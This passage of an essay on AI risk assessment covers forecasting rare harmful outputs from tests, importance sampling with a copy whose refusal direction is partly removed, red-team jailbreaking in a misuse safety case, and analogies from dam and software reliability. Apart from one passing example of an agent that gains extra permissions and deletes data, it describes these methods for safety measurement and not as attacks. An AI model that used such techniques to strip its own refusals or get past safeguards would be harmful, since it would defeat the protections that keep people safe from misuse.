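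Most of these results also rely on a stand-in for harm. To avoid sampling millions of answers, the team usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. A model could word the same instructions in many other ways, so the probability of the sentence is lower than the probability of harm.

A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The method's average log error for the worst query was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the test would have given a log error of 0.47, a factor of three. This is the best evidence for the method because it comes closest to measuring jailbreaks. However, it covers deployments of at most 10,000 queries, and an answer that contains the key word may still be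 useless to someone building a weapon.

None of the forecasts reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues argue that going to billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. That seems too optimistic, because going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as anyone has checked, and a bend in the line anywhere in that range would make the forecast wrong. The experiments also drew test and deployment queries from the same source and assumed that attackers do not adapt.

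Rough forecasts can still be useful for smaller decisions. The team used forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate attacks with a cheap model or a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts led to the correct choice 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. A wrong forecast here wastes some computing time, but before a release it could lead a company to deploy a model with inadequate safeguards.

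### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Fitting the straight line requires a good estimate of *p* for each query, and the probability of a single sentence is a poor estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* begins by measuring *p* through repeated sampling, which is slow. The researchers gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

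| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models would have looked almost equally safe with only one answer sampled per request. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied at least once with four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B. More sampling can even reverse a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the sample reached about 1,000 answers per request.

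The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column, because one wrong verdict in 10,000 is enough to count a request as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, a model that never produced harm would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The Olmo figure shows that the judge did not make mistakes at that rate on every model. The researchers still list the judge as a possible source of error, and its mistakes affect the smallest probabilities most.

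### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is too expensive for routine testing. The paper's solution is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The tester makes an unsafe copy of the model, samples answers from that copy, and then corrects for the fact that the copy produces harm too often. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

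**weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy**

The estimate of *p* is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe copy gives one once in five, and the copy makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

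To make the unsafe copy, the researchers compared the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing, and partly removing it makes the model comply more often. Removing it fully would produce more harm, but also answers the original would almost never write, so the weights would vary too much. The researchers therefore tested many settings on a tenth of the requests, including some that mixed the two models or switched back to the original partway through an answer, and kept the one expected to give the steadiest estimates.

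The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The team could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers of closed models do not.

Because these estimates took less compute, the researchers could also study the effect of rewording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and found that *p* often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of complying from just under one in a million to 19%. The first figure is far too small to check with 10,000 samples, but direct tests showed the same general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response in 100 answers for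 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases.

A low *p* for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request behind it. This supports forecasting from a whole population of queries, which the researchers also tried. They randomly chose 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases as a test set and accurately predicted how likely the other 70%, which stood in for deployment, were to contain a query above a given level of danger. This was an easy version of the task because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. Also, with 25 paraphrases of each request, nearly every request in the deployment set would have had other wordings in the test set.

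### When the unsafe copy fails in a different way

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe copy and the original tend to fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful help once in a million tries and a second kind once in 100,000. The unsafe copy gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in a million. A tester who samples 1,000 answers from the copy will see about 200 of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The tester's estimate of the original's failure rate will be close to one in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

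Worse, the estimate will look reliable, because nearly all repeated runs will agree. About one run in a thousand will include an answer of the second kind, whose weight of ten will raise the estimate of *p* to about 1%, roughly a thousand times too high. The errors would cancel if averaged over many thousands of runs, but a developer will do only a few.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and present a method to reduce it. They retrain a copy of the model, rather than steering activations, to make the rare event more common, and penalise the copy when it drifts too far from the original. They can start without examples of the event if they have a related signal that covers all the ways the event can happen. For instance, to study an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data,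 one could train the copy to issue more delete commands, since every such incident requires one.

The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, each with an independently determined reference probability. In one group of events, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training was counted. For events that rare on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability.

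These numbers are impressive and reach the range that matters for large deployments. But the events with the biggest gains concerned whether certain tokens appeared in the output, which is much easier to define and check than whether the output gives useful help with a weapon. The larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues concede that their weights "cannot certify coverage" of kinds of failure that never appeared in the samples.

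Liu and colleagues don't use the unsafe copy. Their method starts many answers from the original model and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, then copies those in the riskier groups and drops some of the rest. Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to end in harm. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share their 2% of the probability, so each copy counts for 0.04%. If five of the 50 end in harm, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

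Since every word comes from the original model, the tester can reuse the answers if the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the definition of a toxic story after sampling. The steering method from *Estimating Tail Risks* then gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The estimate from Liu and colleagues' method stayed within 15% of the reference value. This would help a company that revises its list of dangerous topics every few months. But in the main story experiment, the method was at best about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and it did worse than plain sampling when guided only by the harm score of the unfinished text.

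In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapted methods that physicists have long used to study rare events in simulated molecules. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards difficult text. They repeated this with biases of different strengths and then corrected for the bias. They chose a small model so that they could also generate millions of ordinary stories for comparison. The method could miss an unusual kind of failure if small edits never lead to it from ordinary text. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

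Testers could also combine an unsafe copy of the model with straight-line extrapolation. They would blend the scores from which the two models choose each token, measure how often the blends produce harm, and extend the trend to the original model. If blends with 40%, 50% and 60% of the original gave harmful answers 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the trend would put the original's rate at one in 10 million. This requires fewer samples because harm is common in the blends. But it assumes that the trend continues through a range where nobody has seen a failure, and if the original has a way of failing that the unsafe copy lacks, testing the blends will not reveal it.

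### Training a model to fail predictably

A test can miss a whole kind of failure even when the tester measures every *p* perfectly. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that the straight-line method is usually biased toward forecasting too much risk, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only 34% of forecasts were too low. But the forecast will be too low if some rare type of query is much more dangerous than the rest and the test happens to contain none. Klemeš raised much the same objection to flood curves.

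They built a small example in which a model holds a secret password and must never reveal it. For each password, they wrote 1,870 prompts that try to extract it. Six were adversarial prompts, tuned by a computer search to break the model. A test of 44 prompts had about a seven-in-eight chance of containing none of the six, while a deployment of 891 would contain about three on average. With the original model, forecasts from the test greatly underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in the deployment.

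A developer can retrain a model to make its failures easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum trained theirs to reduce the forecast's error. Their first version often did so by raising the real risk towards the forecast, which is usually too high. They then blocked any change that would increase the risk of a prompt. After that, training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen. It also made leaks far less likely, by about as much as ordinary safety training did, with much less effect on the model's other behaviour.

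This is attractive because a developer who can forecast failures accurately needs a smaller margin for error. The evidence so far comes mainly from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a simple navigation game, though three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar but smaller improvement. The passwords in the final check were new, but the types of prompt were the same as in training. The result therefore doesn't show that the forecast would hold for a type of attack the developer had left out.

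Schwarzer and Niekum also examined tails in a million real ChatGPT conversations. They measured several quantities, including the toxicity of the text and the probability that the next token came from a list of harmful ones. The shapes of the tails differed greatly between quantities and changed with sample size. A developer who finds that a straight line works for toxic language would have to check it again for help with pathogens, where far fewer real queries are available.

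## The case for combining bounds and probabilities

A developer that forecasts rare failures from tests can use the forecast to decide how strong its safeguards should be, and still require some protections regardless of the forecast. Dam engineers who combine the two methods similarly use probabilities to choose a level of protection, but keep fixed standards because the probabilities may be wrong. A misjudged flood curve can leave a dam with a spillway that is far too small, so it makes sense to have a minimum that does not depend on the curve.

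### A probable maximum with a probability

In 2024 the National Academies proposed a new definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) that would make it a mixed standard of this kind. For a given duration, place and area, PMP would be a depth that rainfall has only a tiny chance of exceeding in any one year, under the climate of a stated period. The committee dropped the old definition's upper limit on rainfall and added the climate period so that estimates could change as the climate warms.

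A dam owner would still get a single rainfall depth and have to build for it. But the authorities would first choose an annual exceedance probability (AEP), and meteorologists would then estimate the matching depth. The definition doesn't specify the probability. The National Academies want NOAA and FEMA to develop guidance on it with other federal agencies, the states and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, and would let it vary with location, duration and area.

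For the next several years, meteorologists would keep using the storm catalogue, storm transposition and moisture maximization, but with better data. They would take the rainfall in recent storms from weather radar and reconstruct older storms with computer simulations. They would also add a factor for warming. Air holds roughly 7% more moisture for each degree Celsius of warming, so the simplest version of this adjustment would raise an estimate of 500 mm to about 572 mm for a climate two degrees warmer. Large sets of climate simulations would eventually replace the old procedure. A Model Evaluation Project would first test the simulations and help the profession decide when they are good enough.

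The committee also wants researchers to use climate models to estimate the AEPs of the improved traditional values, and to use those estimates in choosing the new standard. It warns that large changes caused only by a new method would create major problems for users. This concern is sensible, since owners can't rebuild a spillway every time the method changes, but it may tie the new standard to the old one. A single AEP could not match the old standard at every dam. If the authorities chose one in a million everywhere, a dam whose present PMP has an AEP of one in 10,000 would have to handle more rain than now, and a dam at one in 10 million would have to handle less.

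Federal law calls for a plan to update probable maximum precipitation (PMP) estimates within six years of the committee's report and at least every ten years after that (U.S. Code, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*). NOAA has started with the storm data. Its *Learning from the past* announced an online library of ten extreme storms, and still described PMP as the maximum amount of precipitation that could fall in an area. The library had 40 storms by October 2026, according to *Project Updates* by Mahoney (2026), who leads the project. They date from 1996 to 2024, so the library does not yet include the 1942 Smethport storm, on which many eastern estimates depend. The Army Corps of Engineers is separately loading older storms into its own database.

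NOAA expects the first of its long, fine-scale simulations in early to mid 2027. A working group on the definition, the statistics and the testing of models was still in draft in October. The project's schedule runs to 2030, but the infrastructure law was due to fund it only until September 2026. Mahoney wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear what funding would follow.

### The many ways a dam can fail

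Risk-informed decision making starts from the ways a dam could fail, which engineers call failure modes. For each one, they draw an event tree that begins with an event such as a flood and branches wherever things could go well or badly. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching the end of it.

An invented embankment dam might have three failure modes:

| Failure mode | What has to happen | Chance per year |
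|---|---|---|
| Too much water | A flood exceeds the spillway's capacity (1 in 100,000) and the overflow breaches the dam (1 in 2) | 1 in 200,000 |
| Jammed gate | A 1,000-year flood arrives, a spillway gate fails to open (1 in 50) and the overflow breaches the dam (1 in 2) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Leak | Seeping water starts to carry soil away (1 in 500), the filter inside the dam fails to stop it (1 in 10) and nobody notices in time (1 in 10) | 1 in 50,000 |

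Together these give about a one in 29,000 chance of failure each year. A spillway large enough to remove the first risk would reduce the total by a seventh. If more frequent inspections halved the chance of missing a leak, they would reduce the total by twice as much and probably cost far less.

The engineers then estimate how many people each kind of failure would kill. If officials usually evacuate the valley during a great flood, a breach during the flood might kill 20 people, while a leak on a dry day might kill 100. On those figures, leaks account for about 87% of the expected deaths. An owner who considered only the probable maximum flood would spend the money on the smaller risk.

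But the answer depends on a guess about how often people miss a leak. If that figure is anywhere between one in three and one in 100, the yearly chance of failure from leaks is between one in 15,000 and one in 500,000. At one in 500,000, it would be the smallest of the three risks. For this reason the National Academies call a numerical assessment of uncertainty a key element of the approach. The present PMP cannot include one, because nobody knows which storms are missing from the catalogue.

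An event tree also covers only the failures that somebody thought of. At Edenville, it would have shown the danger only if engineers had included the sudden liquefaction of loose sand. This is a good reason to keep some fixed requirements, such as a minimum flood capacity and a spare gate, even where the calculated benefit looks small.

### Five other industries

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at how five industries combine the two approaches. It calls an analysis deterministic when engineers must show that a system survives a listed accident, however unlikely, and probabilistic when they estimate how likely and how harmful many accidents are.

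| Industry | Fixed tests and requirements | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive listed accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, even if a safety system also fails | Estimates of how often the core would be damaged, radiation would escape and people would be harmed |
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of each hazard |
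| Cybersecurity | Scores for how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely anyone is to exploit it | Simulations of yearly losses in money, which insurers want |
| Finance | Banks must withstand set scenarios, such as a severe recession | Estimates of how much a portfolio could lose |
| US Navy submarines | Inspectors need verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

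Touzet and colleagues conclude that every industry they surveyed combines bounds and probabilities, but this is true only in a loose sense. A severity score for a software flaw doesn't guarantee anything, and the Navy refuses to use probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. The survey also describes what industries do, which is weaker evidence for combining the two than a comparison of safety records would be.

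The most instructive case is nuclear regulation, which at first relied mainly on analyzing a list of specified accidents. In 1975 the federal Reactor Safety Study combined event trees with fault trees, which work backwards from a failed safety system to the faults that could have caused it. Four years later, a series of equipment failures and human errors damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island. The new methods were well suited to analyzing this kind of accident, which the older approach had struggled to foresee. Regulators kept the listed accidents as a minimum and added the probabilities.

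For AI, Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also argue that some harms are so severe that developers should have to prove their probability is zero. Their own survey does not support so strong a demand. Fixed requirements in other industries guarantee only that a system will survive a particular accident, not that no catastrophe will happen. For example, an airliner must survive the loss of one engine, but the rule does not cover the loss of all of them.

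They acknowledge that nobody can yet provide such proofs for AI, so they want more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Engineers can list the accidents a reactor must survive because they designed it from physical principles, whereas developers train a model on data and can't fully explain how it works. The model may gain abilities nobody expected or find ways around a rule.

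Developers could adopt more modest fixed requirements now. For example, following the Navy's demand for verified evidence, a company could have to show regularly that its classifiers are switched on for every route by which anyone can reach a model. This check could have found the 11-month gap in Anthropic's screening of its contractors without an estimate of how often the classifiers fail.

### A safety case for misuse

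A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that developers had many test results for their safeguards but no agreed way to use them to decide on release. Institute staff therefore helped write *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which connects test results to a release decision for a hypothetical assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

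The argument covers only "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice makes an "attempt" by spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer must first have experts confirm that the assistant could not raise the risk above the limit in any other way. That would be hard for a model like Claude Mythos 5, whose dangers are not limited to misuse by novices.

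The developer then measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of the attack, and a red team of paid testers tries to get the assistant to answer them. The testers may reword the requests and try them in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards, and plots the number of requests each tester gets answered against the hours spent. Testers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to look good.

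Banning the testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite identity checks.

The next step is the uplift model, which turns those hours into harm:

**yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per successful attempt × average chance of success**

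A novice's chance of success depends on how long they keep working, so the developer averages that chance over everyone who tries. Safeguards lower this chance by slowing people down. If evading them turns one month's work into three, a novice who works for three months gets only as far as they would in one month with an unprotected assistant.

In the following invented example, 100 novices a year make an attempt and each success kills 1,000 people.

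| Time a novice spends | Share of novices | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, assistant without safeguards | Chance, assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.15% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **6.5** | **136** | **18** |

The safeguarded assistant adds 18 − 6.5, or 11.5 expected deaths a year, compared with 129.5 for the unprotected one. The developer would compare the 11.5 with whatever limit it has accepted. (In the published formula, the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which seems to be a misprint.)

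The calculation assumes, among other things, that attempts are independent, that the number of attempts each year is fixed, and that novices ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. The researchers say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose all of them so that they overstate the risk.

### Responding to a jailbreak

The safety case continues after release. The red team keeps attacking the live system, searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as a criminal would, and feeds new results into the uplift model. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

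To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, after which the assistant behaved as if it had no safeguards. Harm rose gradually, because novices still needed time to do the rest of the work. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit.

The researchers assume a universal jailbreak rather than estimating the chance of one, much as nuclear regulators assume a broken pipe. They then ask whether the developer could act in time. This puts a worst-case bound inside a probabilistic model. The bound is the most persuasive part of the safety case because it would still hold if the red team had badly overestimated the safeguards.

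Still, subtracting the one-month deadline from the three months leaves only two months to discover the jailbreak, and people who find one may keep it secret. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't inspire more attempts. If an attack took days instead of months, a one-month deadline would be far too long. The researchers leave such threats to future work.

They describe the whole thing as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. If 20% of novices in the invented example persisted for a year instead of 10%, and correspondingly fewer gave up after a month, the assistant would add 21.5 deaths a year instead of 11.5, even though the safeguards and the red team's results had not changed.

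### Estimates from experts

Where measurements are missing, risk modellers ask experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a method in which cybersecurity experts look at increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model can solve, then estimate an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack with that model's help. SaferAI, the organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine, a process that took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

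Some AI safety researchers think it would be better to show experts the AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. Suppose ten groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million, or $20 million if AI doubles the success rate. But easier profits might attract ten more groups, which would raise the damage to $40 million, and frightened companies might then improve their defences enough to bring it back to $20 million. An expert asked for the total can account for these reactions, which a calculation that multiplies independent numbers leaves out.

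Critics also distrust the agreement experts reach on narrow questions. If experts agree on every small step but disagree about the total, their dispute is about how the steps combine, and the modeller has settled that question without saying so.

People who build these models reply that experts asked for a total may be imagining quite different attacks, so it's hard to know what their disagreement means. A model broken into steps also shows where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to decide what to fix. Some older research on expert judgement favours asking smaller questions, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on AI-assisted attacks. It would be worth using both, because a large gap between the results would suggest that the model has left something out or that the experts had not thought through the steps.

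Asking assessors for less precision may also help. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) has them place each likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues think exact figures make little sense when nobody has records of similar events. Engineers can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. The paper compares assessing modern AI to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

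Giving estimates as bands avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they are multiplied. If an assessor knows each of three factors only to within a factor of ten, their product covers a thousandfold range. That is about as wide as the uncertainty in the estimated annual exceedance probability of the probable maximum precipitation at Whittier Narrows Dam.

### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

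Uplift is the factor that modellers would most like to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of it in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represent steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

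The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even that difference could have been due to chance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

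A modeller can use that range to estimate how often attempts would succeed with AI. If 100 attempts a year each had a 0.1% chance of success without AI, we would expect one success a decade. Multiplying that chance by 1.42 gives one about every seven years, and the top of the range gives one about every four. Without the trial, the modeller might have guessed that AI multiplies the chance by ten.

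The figure is harder to apply to a whole project. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for the three central tasks gives 2.9, but the researchers' estimate for completing all three is only 1.32. The tasks differed, and someone who is good at one is probably good at the next, so the chances of success don't simply multiply. The same problem of independence affects the cyberattack models.

In a companion study to the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the central tasks. The predictions were about five times the actual rate for the first group and twice the actual rate for the second. On another question, experts might have underestimated success, since growing cells turned out to be easier than the researchers expected. A safety case that depends on expert estimates of success rates could easily be wrong by this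 much.

The trial doesn't measure how much help a skilled team would get, or how well a novice would do with the models of late 2026. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the steps into one project. Four in ten of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A developer could use the measured 1.42 for ordinary novices with mid-2025 models, but would need a separate bound for more capable people and newer models.

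### When most of the inputs are judgements

A combined approach can have the faults of both methods. A probabilistic model depends on guesses about rare events, and a fixed standard may be too strict or too weak without anyone knowing. If a developer may choose whichever method gives the more convenient answer, the combination will protect people less than either method used consistently. Requiring a release to pass both protects people more, but it will also block some safe releases.

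Cautious inputs also compound when a model multiplies them. If a developer sets each of five inputs three times too high to be safe, the result is 243 times too high, and a true figure of 0.1 deaths a year becomes about 24. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that evaluations this conservative may amount to "crying wolf". The result is no longer a realistic estimate, and if the model omits some kind of attacker, it isn't a reliable upper limit either. Like PMP estimates, it has an unknown margin that varies from case to case.

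Supporters of explicit models reply that people make these judgements anyway, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. The Reactor Safety Study is an example. Critics attacked its figures, and the nuclear regulator withdrew its support for parts of the study in 1979, but engineers could see which assumptions were wrong and improve them. The study had also identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk before the accident at Three Mile Island confirmed this.

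This is a strong reply when a developer publishes its inputs. Anyone who doubts that only 10% of novices would persist for a year can enter 20% and see the estimate of added deaths nearly double. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the "holistic process" the company used to judge whether gpt-oss had reached its High threshold. But publishing an input doesn't settle its value. A red team can measure the time needed to break a safeguard, and a laboratory trial can measure uplift, but neither can show how many people will try to build a weapon next year.

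A developer should therefore report a range and decide beforehand what to do if the limit falls inside it. If a model might add anywhere from one to 100 deaths a year and the limit is ten, choosing the middle of the range would hide the uncertainty. In such cases, the developer should apply the fixed standard and keep the stronger safeguards until better evidence narrows the range.

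## What tests can prove about a very small failure rate

More testing can narrow such a range, but only slowly. Suppose a model passes *N* independent tests in a row. If its true failure rate is *p*, the exposure formula puts the chance of that clean record at (1 − p)^N. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N**

If *n* independent tests all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of *n* clean tests, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit is therefore about one in 1,000, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. If one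 test fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

A company whose model answers billions of queries a day can run three million test queries. The failure rate per determined attempt is much harder to test. In the example safety case for misuse, each attempt takes more than two weeks. At that rate, one tester would need more than 11 years to make the 300 attempts, all unsuccessful, that would show that fewer than 1% succeed. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 succeed would take about 115 years.

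### Which tests count

The rule of three assumes that the tester picks each query at random from the mix the model will meet in use, that the model stays the same throughout, and that the results are independent of one another given the failure rate. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 requests and rewords each one 1,000 times. If all the versions of a request pass or fail together, the three million queries count as only 3,000 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. In practice, rewording often changes the result, so the effective number of tests lies somewhere between 3,000 and three million and can't be calculated from the number of queries alone.

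Small departures from independence can change the answer significantly, according to earlier work cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

### Software for aircraft and reactors

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants encountered these limits decades ago. Some aircraft systems may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

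Engineers had hoped to demonstrate very small failure rates faster by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, meeting the aircraft standard would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. AI developers who patch jailbreaks one at a time may well see the same pattern.

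Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

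The same problem affects layered safeguards. Suppose a model's refusal training and a separate classifier each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. A request gets past both once in a million if their misses are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same requests defeat both. Testing each layer alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the developer has to test the two together and again needs about three million dangerous requests to confirm the one-in-a-million rate.

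Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system has to act only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show that it meets the aircraft standard. AI safeguards partly fit this description. A classifier may receive few dangerous requests in a year, while a tester can send it millions of artificial ones in a week. This speed helps only if the artificial requests resemble the real ones.

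### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no previous opinion of a program should conclude from a clean record. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program lasts another *t* hours is:

**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000 without one, and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. By the same formula, if a model gave a million answers without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next billion would be about one in 1,000.

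An observer who wants to claim more needs another source of confidence, such as the developer's past record. If a method has produced *n* good systems in *n* tries, and the observer started out neutral, the chance that the next one is good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in ten tries, that chance is 11/12, so the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even 11/12 may be too high, because a new AI model is usually more capable than the earlier ones.

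Designers can avoid relying on such a small failure rate by making the wider system safe even if the software fails more often. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidance did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The experts who reviewed the Sizewell B reactor could not agree that the evidence supported even that figure, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The reviewers found that the plant would still be safe enough if the software failed once in 1,000 demands, partly because it had a simpler hardware backup. Later tests supported the 1-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

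The software-reliability results do not rule out useful reliability estimates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. An AI developer could follow the Sizewell example by claiming only as much for its safeguards as tests can show, and relying on barriers outside the model, such as checks on who can order synthetic DNA, to cover the remaining risk.

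### A worst case inside the statistics

A prior is a set of probabilities describing what an observer believes before seeing any tests. Few people can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. An analyst then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

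In the simplest case, which Bishop and colleagues worked out, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands and says nothing about the other 1%. The least favourable prior puts that 1% on a system that always fails. If *x* is the doubt and *y* is the claimed failure rate, the chance of failure on the next demand is then:

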